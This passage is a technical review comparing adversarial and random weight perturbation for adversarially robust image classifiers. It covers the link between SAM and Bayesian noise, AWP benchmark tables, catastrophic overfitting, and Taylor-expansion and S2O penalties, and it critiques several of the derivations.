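Despite these differences, a theorem connects SAM's maximum with an average over Gaussian noise. Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, start from the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[L(w+v)\big]+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

which is RWP with isotropic noise and a penalty on large weights. In Bayesian terms, minimizing it finds the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the weights.

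They treat the negative of the average loss as a function of the Gaussian's mean and variance, expressed in suitable coordinates. They then replace it with the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it, known as its Fenchel biconjugate. Computing this function involves a search over all Gaussians for the one that makes a certain average largest. An average can't exceed the maximum of the quantity being averaged, but a very narrow Gaussian centred near the maximum comes as close to it as one likes. The average therefore turns into a maximum, and for fixed $\sigma$ the new objective is, up to a constant,

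$$\max_v\Big[L(w+v)-\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big]+\frac{\delta'}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

This is SAM with a penalty on long shifts instead of a fixed limit on their length. By the theorem, for every SAM radius $r$ and weight penalty $\delta$, some $\sigma$ and $\delta'$ give the same minimizer.

In the proof, the best shift under the penalty satisfies $v=\sigma^2\nabla L(w+v)$. Under the fixed limit, the best shift also points along $\nabla L(w+v)$ and has length $r$. The two conditions agree when $\sigma^2=r/\|\nabla L(w+v)\|$.

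The theorem has several assumptions:

- The loss is continuous and has a lower bound, and some quadratic function lies above it everywhere.
- SAM's best shift uses the full length $r$. This fails if the loss has a local maximum inside the ball, which Möllenhoff and Khan consider unlikely near a flat minimum.
- The Gaussians in the search can have any variance. The step from average to maximum fails if the covariance is fixed, because the Gaussian can't then shrink to a point. Only afterwards does the theorem hold $\sigma$ fixed.

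The theorem is stated for minimizers, but the proof only matches stationary points, where the derivatives with respect to the weights and the shift are both zero. The theorem also concerns the exact maximum over one ball for the whole network, whereas SAM takes a single gradient step and AWP limits each layer separately.

The theorem also doesn't make SAM equivalent to RWP, since the convex replacement can differ greatly from the average loss. Suppose the illustrative network's gradient points along the direction of highest curvature, and its numbers hold at a solution. The gradient norm after the shift is then $1+0.05\times100=6$, so the matching $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.05/6}\approx0.09$. Actual Gaussian noise with that standard deviation would have a length of about 290 and raise the loss by about 42 in the quadratic approximation, compared with 0.175 for the gradient step. Li and colleagues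 say that RWP still lags behind in experiments, despite the theoretical connection, because nobody can compute the biconjugate for a real network and both methods only approximate their objectives.

### Equal length or equal effect?

A fair comparison of AWP and RWP can give both perturbations either the same length or the same effect on the loss. In the illustrative network, a gradient step raises the loss 140,000 times as much as a random step of the same length. To raise the loss equally, the random step must be about 374 times as long as the gradient step, and 140,000 is roughly the square of 374.

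Comparing random and gradient steps of equal length isolates the effect of direction. However, if RWP at $\gamma=0.005$ leaves robust accuracy unchanged, that is probably because noise this small barely changes the loss. Larger random perturbations might still help.

Scaling random noise to raise the loss as much as a gradient step makes the comparison fairer, but the two still produce different training updates. The update uses the gradient at the shifted weights, which is approximately $g+Hv$. Suppose the illustrative network has 100 directions with curvature 100, one of them along the gradient, and no curvature elsewhere. The gradient step then adds a vector $Hv$ of length 5, always in the gradient's direction. The random step of length 18.7 adds a vector of length about 6, in a direction that changes with every draw and averages to zero. Since the original gradient has length 1, most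 of each update made with a random step is noise, which helps explain why large random perturbations make training hard to converge.

The ratio required for an equal-effect comparison changes with the step length, as the formula shows, and with the weights, so noise that matches AWP at the start of training may be too strong or too weak by the end. The comparison also depends on whether the experimenter attacks the images again after shifting the weights.

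The more practical approach is to try a range of sizes for each method and compare the best results. This shows which method works better, but it can't separate the effect of direction from that of size. If AWP does better, the reason could be that the steep directions matter for robustness, or that AWP can raise the loss substantially while keeping the weights close to their original values.

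## Which gives higher robust accuracy when everything else is held equal?

AWP gives higher robust accuracy than RWP in the one experiment that directly compares them over a wide range of perturbation sizes. In that experiment, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, AWP clearly raised robust test accuracy, while RWP left it almost unchanged or lowered it. I would trust this ranking for the network tested, but there is little evidence on RWP. In a later experiment, on a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, the random-noise control did considerably better than RWP did in the first.

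### The direct comparison

Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method. Both methods used an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255, with 10-step PGD in training and 20-step PGD in testing. Training lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. They tried relative perturbation sizes $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 2 so that each method could be tested at a size that suited it.

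| Method | Relative size $\gamma$ | Weight loss landscape | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 0.001 to 0.01 | Flatter | Clearly higher |
| RWP | Up to 0.3 | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| RWP | 0.6 and above | Flatter | Lower |

The second row is expected because a short random step barely changes the loss. In the third row, with $\gamma=1$, RWP produced a loss landscape about as flat as AWP did at $\gamma=0.005$, but the noise made the network hard to train. Robust accuracy on the training images fell severely, and test accuracy fell too.

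Noise makes up half of the squared length of the shifted weight vector at $\gamma=1$, about 26% at $\gamma=0.6$, and 8% at $\gamma=0.3$.

Testing a range of noise sizes makes this a stronger test than comparing the two perturbations only at equal size. Wu and colleagues increased the noise to as much as 400 times AWP's usual shift of 0.005, and it went from having almost no effect to doing harm. A useful size could still exist in the fairly narrow range between 0.3 and 0.6, where they describe no results.

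It is also surprising that AWP matched RWP on flatness, because Wu and colleagues plot the loss landscape along random directions, and RWP trains for low loss along such directions. AWP did this with a weight perturbation 200 times smaller and without ruining the fit to the training images.

### How much does AWP gain over early stopping?

The size of AWP's gain depends on whether we compare it with plain AT's best checkpoint or its last. Wu and colleagues report the following percentages for the same network, averaged over five runs. They also tested weight penalties and two forms of data augmentation: cutout, which masks part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images.

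| Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 | 84.56 |
| AT with $L_1$ penalty | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 | 83.42 |
| AT with $L_2$ penalty | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 | 81.97 |
| AT with cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 | 83.46 |
| AT with mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 | 78.50 |
| AT-AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 | 81.11 |

At the last checkpoint, AWP is 10.29 points ahead of plain AT. Most of that lead comes from the 8.35 points that plain AT loses to robust overfitting, which early stopping would also prevent. AWP's gain over early stopping is 2.60 points, measured at the best checkpoint.

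AWP raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy and also reduces the late decline to only 0.66 points, so the choice of checkpoint hardly matters. The other four methods also reduce the decline, but none raises the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by more than 0.08 points.

AWP lowers clean accuracy by 3.57 percentage points at the best checkpoint. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the AWP network classifies about 260 more images correctly under attack and about 357 fewer without an attack. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how often the network will face an attacker.

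However, AWP can raise both robust and clean accuracy, whereas mixup lowered clean accuracy by 6.81 points and barely improved robust accuracy. With $L_2$ attacks of size 128/255 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy from 69.15% to 72.69% and clean accuracy from 89.57% to 90.18%. Under $L_\infty$ attacks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised robust accuracy from 53.36% to 59.12% and clean accuracy from 92.18% to 93.85%. Under $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 27.22% to 30.71% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.33% to 54.19%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the drop in clean accuracy appears on the CIFAR datasets because natural images are more complicated than digits.

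### Does AWP's gain survive AutoAttack?

AWP still improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although for plain AT the gain is smaller than under PGD. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared some of their results with a public leaderboard, so the baseline and AWP networks in a pair may not come from identical training runs. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, by Chaojian Yu and colleagues, is a useful check because it reports the same comparisons on the same architecture.

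| Training | Reported by | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | Wu and colleagues | 52.60 | 54.04 | 1.44 |
| Plain AT | Yu and colleagues | 52.18 | 53.63 | 1.45 |
| TRADES | Wu and colleagues | 53.08 | 56.17 | 3.09 |
| TRADES | Yu and colleagues | 52.64 | 55.32 | 2.68 |

Both groups report results from the best checkpoint, so these gains are in addition to those from early stopping. Under 20-step PGD, Wu and colleagues found gains of 2.04 points for plain AT and 2.94 for TRADES. The gain for plain AT is therefore about a third smaller under the stricter attack, while the gain for TRADES does not shrink. AWP also reduces clean accuracy less on this network, with plain AT losing only 0.50 points and TRADES gaining 0.71.

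The results with additional training data are mixed. With robust self-training, which applies TRADES to additional unlabelled images, robust accuracy went from 59.53% to 60.05% in Wu and colleagues' experiments and from 59.71% to 59.80% in Yu and colleagues'. But when Wu and colleagues added AWP to a method that pre-trains on additional data and then fine-tunes, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 54.92% to 57.39%, a larger gain than with plain AT.

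PGD is still not a safe test for networks trained with AWP. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports ten runs of TRADES with AWP on CIFAR-100 at each of two penalty weights. With $\beta=1$, the networks averaged 28.80% accuracy against PGD-10 but only 10.05% against AutoAttack, and with $\beta=3$ they averaged 31.80% and 16.23%. All twenty runs were unstable. The paper tested AWP as a possible way to smooth away the local ruggedness that makes PGD fail. It attributes the result to small rugged areas that remain even when the loss landscape as a whole is flatter.

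### How solid is the result for random noise?

I think the evidence is solid enough to rank the two methods on this network, but too narrow to show that random noise is useless. Wu and colleagues tested AWP on three datasets, under two kinds of attack and with several training methods. They tested RWP on one network, one dataset and one kind of attack, and give its robust accuracy only as a curve in a figure. "Almost no improvement" on that curve could still mean a gain of half a point, but is much less likely to mean a gain of 2.60 points.

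They don't report AutoAttack results for RWP either. This probably doesn't matter much, because PGD usually overstates robustness, and RWP didn't gain much even under PGD. AutoAttack could show a larger gain only if PGD overstated plain AT's robustness more than RWP's. That's possible, but I don't see a reason to expect it.

I'm more worried that Wu and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the images before or after adding the random noise. If they attacked first, some of the harm from large noise could come from training on images that no longer fool the noisy network well.

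They also describe a fixed $\gamma$ for each run. Jacobson and colleagues found that, in training on unattacked images, adjusting the perturbation strength as the loss landscape changed improved optimization. Li and colleagues also developed variants of RWP that converge better and can therefore use larger noise. Neither result shows that a schedule would make RWP competitive in adversarial training, but random perturbation can probably do better than plain Gaussian noise at a fixed size.

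The four published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* don't discuss the comparison with random perturbations. The reviewers mostly asked for theory, but they also raised the extra computation and lower clean accuracy, and one wanted results on larger datasets. One reviewer worried that a network whose weights are constantly perturbed might struggle to learn, which is what happened with large random noise. Another pointed out that training could shrink the difference $\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$ by raising $\rho(w)$, the loss at the unshifted weights. Similarly, RWP at large $\gamma$ produced a flat landscape around a poorly trained network.

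Few later papers seem to have repeated the comparison. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) covers random weight perturbation and AWP under separate headings, but one of the random methods it lists, DeepAugment, adds noise to the weights of image-to-image models, such as those that sharpen images. Another is the Taylor-expansion method of Jin and colleagues, who tested reshaped noise with and without AWP. AWP has become a standard reference point. *GRAPE* (2026) treats it as representative of methods that stabilize adversarial training by perturbing or smoothing the weights, and *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes its procedure in work on fine-tuning models that process both images and text.

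### When does a worst-case shift reduce robustness?

Yu and colleagues found that weight shifts that raise the loss more do not always give higher robust accuracy. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AWP shifts of up to eight times a reference size. Small shifts improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it significantly. The researchers attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity, since withstanding large weight shifts leaves less of it for withstanding altered images.

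They conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Their results support this as the main reason, but not the only one. At the last checkpoint, AWP raised robust accuracy from 45.08% to 54.64%, and early stopping alone would have provided about three quarters of that gain. At the best checkpoint, AWP still raised it from 52.32% to 55.54%. One possible reason is that a network that doesn't overfit can keep improving after the learning rate falls.

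To find out which images matter, they sorted the adversarial examples by loss and used only some of them to compute the weight perturbation. Robust overfitting disappeared when they used low-loss examples but remained when they used high-loss ones, and robustness also got worse in the latter case. They infer that robust overfitting comes from memorizing easy examples, and that perturbing the weights to raise the loss on hard ones is unnecessary.

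After PGD-10 has altered the images, their method computes the weight gradient using only examples whose loss is at most 1.7, the threshold for CIFAR-10. A loss of 1.7 means that the network gives the true label a probability of about 18%, compared with 10% for a uniform guess over ten classes. The method takes up to ten ascent steps, stopping sooner if no example remains below the threshold, and then updates the weights on the whole batch. Early in training most losses are above 1.7, so the method perturbs the weights little or not at all, much like a warm-up whose length depends on the network's progress.

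On the PreAct ResNet-18, the best accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 55.54% with AWP to 58.55% with the threshold. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was much smaller, from 30.89% to 31.17%. The WideResNet-34-10 results call for some caution:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 86.52 | 55.47 | 52.18 |
| AT-AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 53.63 |
| AT-AWP with loss threshold | 86.86 | 62.87 | 54.61 |
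| TRADES-AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.32 |
| TRADES-AWP with loss threshold | 86.14 | 60.45 | 57.20 |

With plain AT, adding the threshold to AWP raises robust accuracy by 4.30 points under PGD but only 0.98 under AutoAttack. This gap suggests that part of the PGD gain comes from the network becoming harder for PGD in particular to attack, although Yu and colleagues say that their improvement doesn't come from gradient masking, where a network resists an attack because its gradients are uninformative. The result with TRADES is more convincing, since AutoAttack accuracy rises by 1.88 points, more than PGD accuracy does. The threshold also raises clean accuracy in both cases, and with plain AT this makes up for the clean accuracy lost by using AWP.

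Yu and colleagues conclude that training doesn't need the worst-case weight perturbation, but they still choose every perturbation by gradient ascent. Their experiments vary which examples supply the gradient and how often training uses it. Because they don't test random perturbations, their results don't support using random noise.

### A random-noise control in single-step training

Single-step adversarial training replaces PGD-10 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters each image with one large gradient step. It takes much less compute, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks falls almost to zero within a few iterations while the network remains robust to FGSM. This collapse is much more abrupt than the robust overfitting described earlier.

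Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, traced the collapse mainly to the network's early layers. Those layers became sensitive to random weight shifts first, and a few directions in their weights came to dominate. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network cut its accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised its accuracy under PGD slightly, to 2.65%. Lin and colleagues call these weights "pseudo-robust shortcuts" because they protect the network against the training attack but not against stronger ones.

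Their remedy, layer-aware perturbation (LAP), shifts the weights along the gradient but differs from AWP in three ways. First, the shifts are largest in the early layers. For layer $l$ of $L$, the relative size is

$$\lambda_l=\beta\Big(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{0.3}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ now sets the overall strength of the weight shift. In an 18-layer network, the second layer gets about 35% of the first layer's relative shift, the fifth about 17% and the last less than 1%. Second, the program computes the image and weight perturbations in the same backward pass, from unaltered images. Third, it never removes the weight shift after the update, so successive shifts accumulate.

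Lin and colleagues then replaced parts of this design, including the gradient direction. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255, twice the usual one, and tuned $\beta$ for each version. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Weight perturbation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67 | 0.00 |
| Original AWP | 88.47 | 0.00 |
| AWP with accumulated shifts | 30.00 | 12.53 |
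| LAP | 64.83 | 15.69 |
| LAP with random noise | 53.87 | 11.22 |

This control is better than Wu and colleagues' because it has exact numbers and uses AutoAttack. Direction mattered, since the gradient version was 4.47 points more robust than the random one and 10.96 points more accurate on clean images. But keeping the shifts mattered more in this setting, because random noise was enough to prevent the collapse and gave about 70% of LAP's robust accuracy, while original AWP failed completely.

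The result doesn't directly apply to PGD-based training. The noise in this experiment presumably accumulates, as LAP's shifts do, whereas RWP removes its noise after each update. The table also gives results only from the end of training, without early stopping, so it mostly measures whether a method avoids collapse. At the usual bound of 8/255, the same single-step training didn't collapse even without weight perturbation, and LAP raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 42.88% to 43.14%. Lin and colleagues report no random-perturbation control at that bound.

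The LAP work is also a chapter of Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all occur because the network memorizes particular training patterns too strongly. If so, evidence from single-step training may be more relevant to the PGD case than the different symptoms suggest.

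Later work offers a possible reason why the original AWP failed here. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches as it collapsed during FGSM training, along with a running average of them that stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness to PGD-10. AWP follows the gradient of the training loss. If that loss is nearly flat in the direction of the collapse, AWP will perturb the weights little in that direction, so training won't make the model resistant to the collapse.

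Pan avoids the collapse without perturbing the weights. When robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far, the program resets the weights to their running average. Combined with a loss that encourages similar outputs on clean and altered images, this method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best LAP variant reached 44.97% at the same bound, but the losses and training schedules differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the resets.

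## Can random noise be reshaped so that it improves robust accuracy?

Penalties derived from random weight noise can raise robust accuracy, typically by about one percentage point under AutoAttack, which is usually less than AWP adds. Jin and colleagues gained about this much by adding the Taylor-expansion method to TRADES and to AWP. However, their weight updates contain no sampled noise, so the gain probably comes from the penalty rather than from randomness.

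### From Gaussian noise to a Taylor expansion

The method starts from TRADES, whose penalty compares the network's outputs on a clean image $x$ and its altered version $x'$. Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise $v$, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.01, to the weights in that penalty. They aim to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_w(x),y)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_v\,D\big(f_{w+v}(x),f_{w+v}(x')\big)\Big],$$

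where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\beta=6$. The clean loss uses the unshifted weights, on the assumption that noise this small hardly affects clean accuracy.

The attack on the images uses a single draw of $v$ per batch, but the update needs the average of $D$ over all possible $v$. Jin and colleagues avoid sampling by expanding the network's output around $w$:

$$f_{w+v}(x)\approx f_w(x)+J_xv+\tfrac12 q_x(v).$$

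$J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $q_x(v)$ contains the second-order term for each output. They then split the penalty into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_vD\big(f_{w+v}(x),f_{w+v}(x')\big)\le D\big(f_w(x),f_w(x')\big)+\mathbb{E}_vD(J_xv,J_{x'}v)+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_vD\big(q_x(v),q_{x'}(v)\big).$$

The first part, which they call the zeroth-order term, is the ordinary TRADES penalty. The other two are new.

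The new terms are easiest to understand if $D$ is the squared distance between the outputs. Keeping only the zeroth- and first-order terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_v\|f_{w+v}(x)-f_{w+v}(x')\|^2\approx\|f_w(x)-f_w(x')\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_x-J_{x'}\|^2,$$

because $v$ averages to zero and the cross term disappears. The noise has become a fixed penalty on the difference between $J_x$ and $J_{x'}$. It is large when a small change in the weights affects the output on the clean image differently from the output on the altered one. With $\sigma=0.01$, its coefficient is only 0.0001.

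### Does local convexity give an upper bound?

Jin and colleagues justify the three-part split by Jensen's inequality and the "local convexity" of the loss landscape. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The split needs a similar statement about sums,

$$D(a_1+a_2,\,b_1+b_2)\le D(a_1,b_1)+D(a_2,b_2),$$

which doesn't follow from convexity.

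Squared distance is convex, but its value for a sum of two terms can exceed the sum of its values for each term. If the clean and altered outputs differ by 1 without noise, and the second-order term adds another 1, the squared difference is 4, while the two separate squares add up to 2. The same can happen with cross-entropy, which Jin and colleagues use in their experiments. Suppose there are two classes, and in each of two terms the first class leads by 1 on the clean image and trails by 10 on the altered one. After conversion to probabilities, the combined loss is 17.6, while the separate losses add up to 14.6.

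The inequality does hold for KL divergence when every entry is positive. But if the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so the changes in them add up to zero and some must be negative, and KL is undefined for negative entries. Convexity of the loss in the weights wouldn't help either, since $D$ is a function of the outputs.

Convexity still gives a weaker bound, with larger constants. For squared distance and three terms, the sum on the right must be multiplied by 3. The faulty step therefore matters more for the theory than for the experiments, where Jin and colleagues tune the weight of the new terms. They multiply the first-order term by $\eta$ and the second-order term by $\eta/2$, with $\eta=0.2$ when they use both. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that lowering the training loss lowers the expected loss under noise.

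### What the program minimizes

The paper's appendix replaces the two new terms again, with expressions that don't contain $v$ or $\sigma$. Jin and colleagues first argue that minimizing the first-order term is equivalent to bringing $J_x$ and $J_{x'}$ closer together. They then compare the sums of the derivatives over each row of a layer's weight matrix instead of measuring the full distance. This loses information. If $J_x$ and $J_{x'}$ differ by $+3$ in one entry of a row and $-3$ in another, the squared distance is 18, but the row sums are equal.

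They then replace this distance with another loss. If $r(x)$ is the vector of row sums for image $x$, the first-order term becomes

$$\tfrac12D\big(f_w(x'),\,r(x)-r(x')\big)+\tfrac12D\big(f_w(x),\,r(x')-r(x)\big).$$

The new loss compares the network's outputs with differences between derivatives. Jin and colleagues argue that it pushes each output in a direction that reduces the difference, but they don't prove that it has the same minimum as the original term. They treat the second-order term the same way, using second derivatives.

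Random noise therefore affects training only through the attack on the images. Unlike in RWP, the program computes the update at the unshifted weights, with a deterministic penalty whose strength depends on $\eta$. Computing both derivative terms of the Taylor penalty increased training time by about 42% and doubled memory use, an overhead that a random draw does not have.

### Separate and joint gains

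Jin and colleagues tested the Taylor terms with and without AWP on WideResNet-34-10. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack for $L_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10, without Taylor terms | CIFAR-10, with Taylor terms | CIFAR-100, without Taylor terms | CIFAR-100, with Taylor terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.0 | 54.2 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| TRADES-AWP | 56.2 | 57.4 | 28.6 | 30.2 |

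On CIFAR-10, the Taylor terms alone add 1.2 points and AWP alone adds 3.2. Together they add 4.4 points, exactly the sum of the two. On CIFAR-100, the separate gains are 1.0 and 1.7 points, and the joint gain is 3.3, or 0.6 more than their sum. If the Taylor terms and AWP improved robustness in the same way, we would expect the joint gain to be smaller than the sum, but it isn't on either dataset.

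Two smaller networks, VGG16 and MobileNetV2, give a less consistent ranking:

| Network and dataset | Gain from Taylor terms | Gain from AWP | Sum of the two | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

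The Taylor terms barely change robust accuracy on VGG16 and improve it slightly more than AWP does on MobileNetV2. With $L_2$ attacks on a PreAct ResNet-18, adding the terms to AWP raises AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The first-order term accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, using it alone gives 54.0% robust accuracy without AWP and 57.1% with AWP, and adding the second-order term raises these by 0.2 and 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100 without AWP, the first-order term alone gives 28.1%, slightly better than the two terms together.

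The Taylor terms also raise clean accuracy more than AWP does. On CIFAR-100, they raise it from 60.22% to 62.93%, compared with 60.38% for AWP and 64.71% for both together. Because clean and robust accuracy both increase, the Taylor terms can't simply be trading one for the other, as changing $\beta$ usually does. The robust accuracy gain also doesn't seem specific to gradient-based attacks. Under RayS, which uses only the predicted label, the Taylor terms raised the accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 56.06% to 57.03%.

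### How reliable are the baselines?

Some of the baseline figures come from an earlier paper by mostly the same group. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022) reports robust accuracies of 32.11%, 28.93% and 26.9% for TRADES on CIFAR-100, under PGD-20, CW-20 (a PGD attack with a different loss) and AutoAttack. Jin and colleagues list the same three numbers in 2023, and a new training run would be very unlikely to reproduce all three. However, they list the clean accuracy of TRADES as 60.22% instead of 60.38%, and give 60.38% as the clean accuracy of TRADES-AWP. This may be a copying error.

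The CIFAR-10 baselines are harder to trace. AutoAttack accuracy for TRADES is 52.7% in the 2022 paper and 53.0% in the 2023 paper. TRADES-AWP scores 56.2% in both, though its clean and PGD figures differ. The 2023 figures are within 0.1 points of the original AWP results, so the baselines don't look artificially weak. But Yu and colleagues' result for TRADES-AWP on the same architecture was 0.9 points lower, and that difference between groups is about three quarters of the 1.2-point gain from the Taylor terms.

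Reusing a baseline can bias a comparison if the earlier run used different code or chose its checkpoint differently. Jin and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.40 points over three runs, so a gain of 1.2 points is unlikely to be chance if both networks came from the same training program. Those standard deviations don't account for differences between programs. The exact additivity on CIFAR-10 is also partly luck, since changing any of the four numbers by a few tenths would remove it.

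Tuning $\eta$ adds more uncertainty. With both Taylor terms on a PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6% for $\eta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The smallest $\eta$ gave no improvement over TRADES alone, which reached 48.6% in the 2022 paper, and the results rise and fall without a clear pattern. Jin and colleagues chose 0.2 from these results and then used it on the larger WideResNet, so the WideResNet figures at least don't come from a separate search. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 50.8% rather than 50.3% for $\eta=0.2$.

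### Correlated noise and the S2O penalty

The 2022 paper takes a different approach to noise, second-order statistics optimization (S2O). It treats the weights as random variables whose noise can be correlated, so that a shift in one weight makes a shift in another more likely. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) extend the theory and the experiments.

Both versions start from a PAC-Bayes bound. Let $R_l$ be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$. The 2026 bound for a network with $L$ layers and $n$ training images has the form

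$$\text{robust test error}\le\text{robust training error with margin }\tau+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2c^2\Phi-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\tau^2n}}\right).$$

The training term counts an image as an error unless the true label's score exceeds every other label's score by more than $\tau$. $B$ is the maximum length of the image vector, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $c$ does not depend on the correlations. $\Phi$ increases with the size of the weights and with the correlations between the rows and between the columns of the noise matrix.

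For two weights whose noise has correlation $r$, the determinant of $R_l$ is $1-r^2$. At $r=0$ the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is zero, while at $r=0.9$ the determinant is 0.19, which adds 1.66 to the numerator. Stronger correlation therefore loosens the bound, so S2O tries to reduce the correlation. Because determinants and eigenvalues take a lot of computation during training, S2O instead penalizes the sum of the squared entries of $R_l$. For two weights this sum is $2+2r^2$, which is also lowest at $r=0$.

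This argument for the penalty is weak because whoever applies a PAC-Bayes bound can choose the noise used in the proof. They can always choose independent noise, which minimizes the correlation terms whatever the network's weights are. Reducing the correlations that S2O estimates therefore doesn't improve the best available guarantee. As with AWP, the evidence for S2O has to come from experiments.

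S2O estimates the correlations with the Laplace approximation, which models the plausible weights around a minimum as a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian. Two weights are strongly correlated in this model if changing both together barely affects the loss but changing either alone raises it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. S2O therefore starts from an approximation that combines two much smaller matrices, one from the activations entering the layer and the other from the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. It uses only the activation matrix to estimate the correlations.

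A training step then works as follows:

1. The program attacks the images with PGD-10.
2. It collects the activations $a$ that enter the last layer, separately for the clean and altered images, and averages the products $aa^\top$ over the batch.
3. It inverts each of the two resulting matrices and rescales it so that the diagonal entries are 1. This gives $A_x$ and $A_{x'}$.
4. It adds $\alpha(\|A_x\|_F^2+\|A_{x'}\|_F^2)$ to the adversarial training loss, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and updates the weights.

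The strength $\alpha$ is 0.3 by default and 0.1 for plain AT on CIFAR-10. None of these steps uses random noise. Apart from the sign, the off-diagonal entries of $A_x$ are close to partial correlations, which measure how strongly two activations vary together when the others are held fixed. So in practice, S2O discourages the last layer's inputs from duplicating each other. Implementations have to stabilize the matrices before inverting them, because a batch of 128 images can't give an invertible matrix for the 512 inputs to the last layer of a ResNet-18.

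As a check after training, Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the network's weights and then train it for another 50 epochs at a very low learning rate. They accept the resulting weights as a sample if the loss has changed by no more than 0.05, and compute correlations from many such samples. Both these estimates and the Laplace estimates indicate that S2O reduces the correlations.

### S2O with and without AWP

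The 2026 version repeats the AWP comparison from 2022 with the same figures. All the numbers are AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

| Network and dataset | TRADES | TRADES with S2O | TRADES-AWP | TRADES-AWP with S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

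S2O alone adds 0.7 to 1.4 points, while AWP alone adds 1.6 to 3.5. Combining them gives the best result in two of the three cases. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, adding S2O to AWP raises PGD-20 accuracy from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points, so the PGD gain in that case is not evidence of greater robustness.

S2O also improves PGD-20 accuracy more than AutoAttack accuracy when added to plain AT on a ResNet-18. At $\alpha=0.1$, PGD-20 accuracy rises by 2.34 points, from 52.77% to 55.11%, but AutoAttack accuracy rises by only 1.2, from 47.1% to 48.3%. At $\alpha=0.3$, PGD-20 accuracy is still 1.47 points above plain AT, but AutoAttack accuracy is lower than plain AT's, at 46.5%. The robust generalization gap narrows from 9.56 to 5.12 points at this setting, so a smaller gap under PGD doesn't guarantee higher accuracy under a stronger attack.

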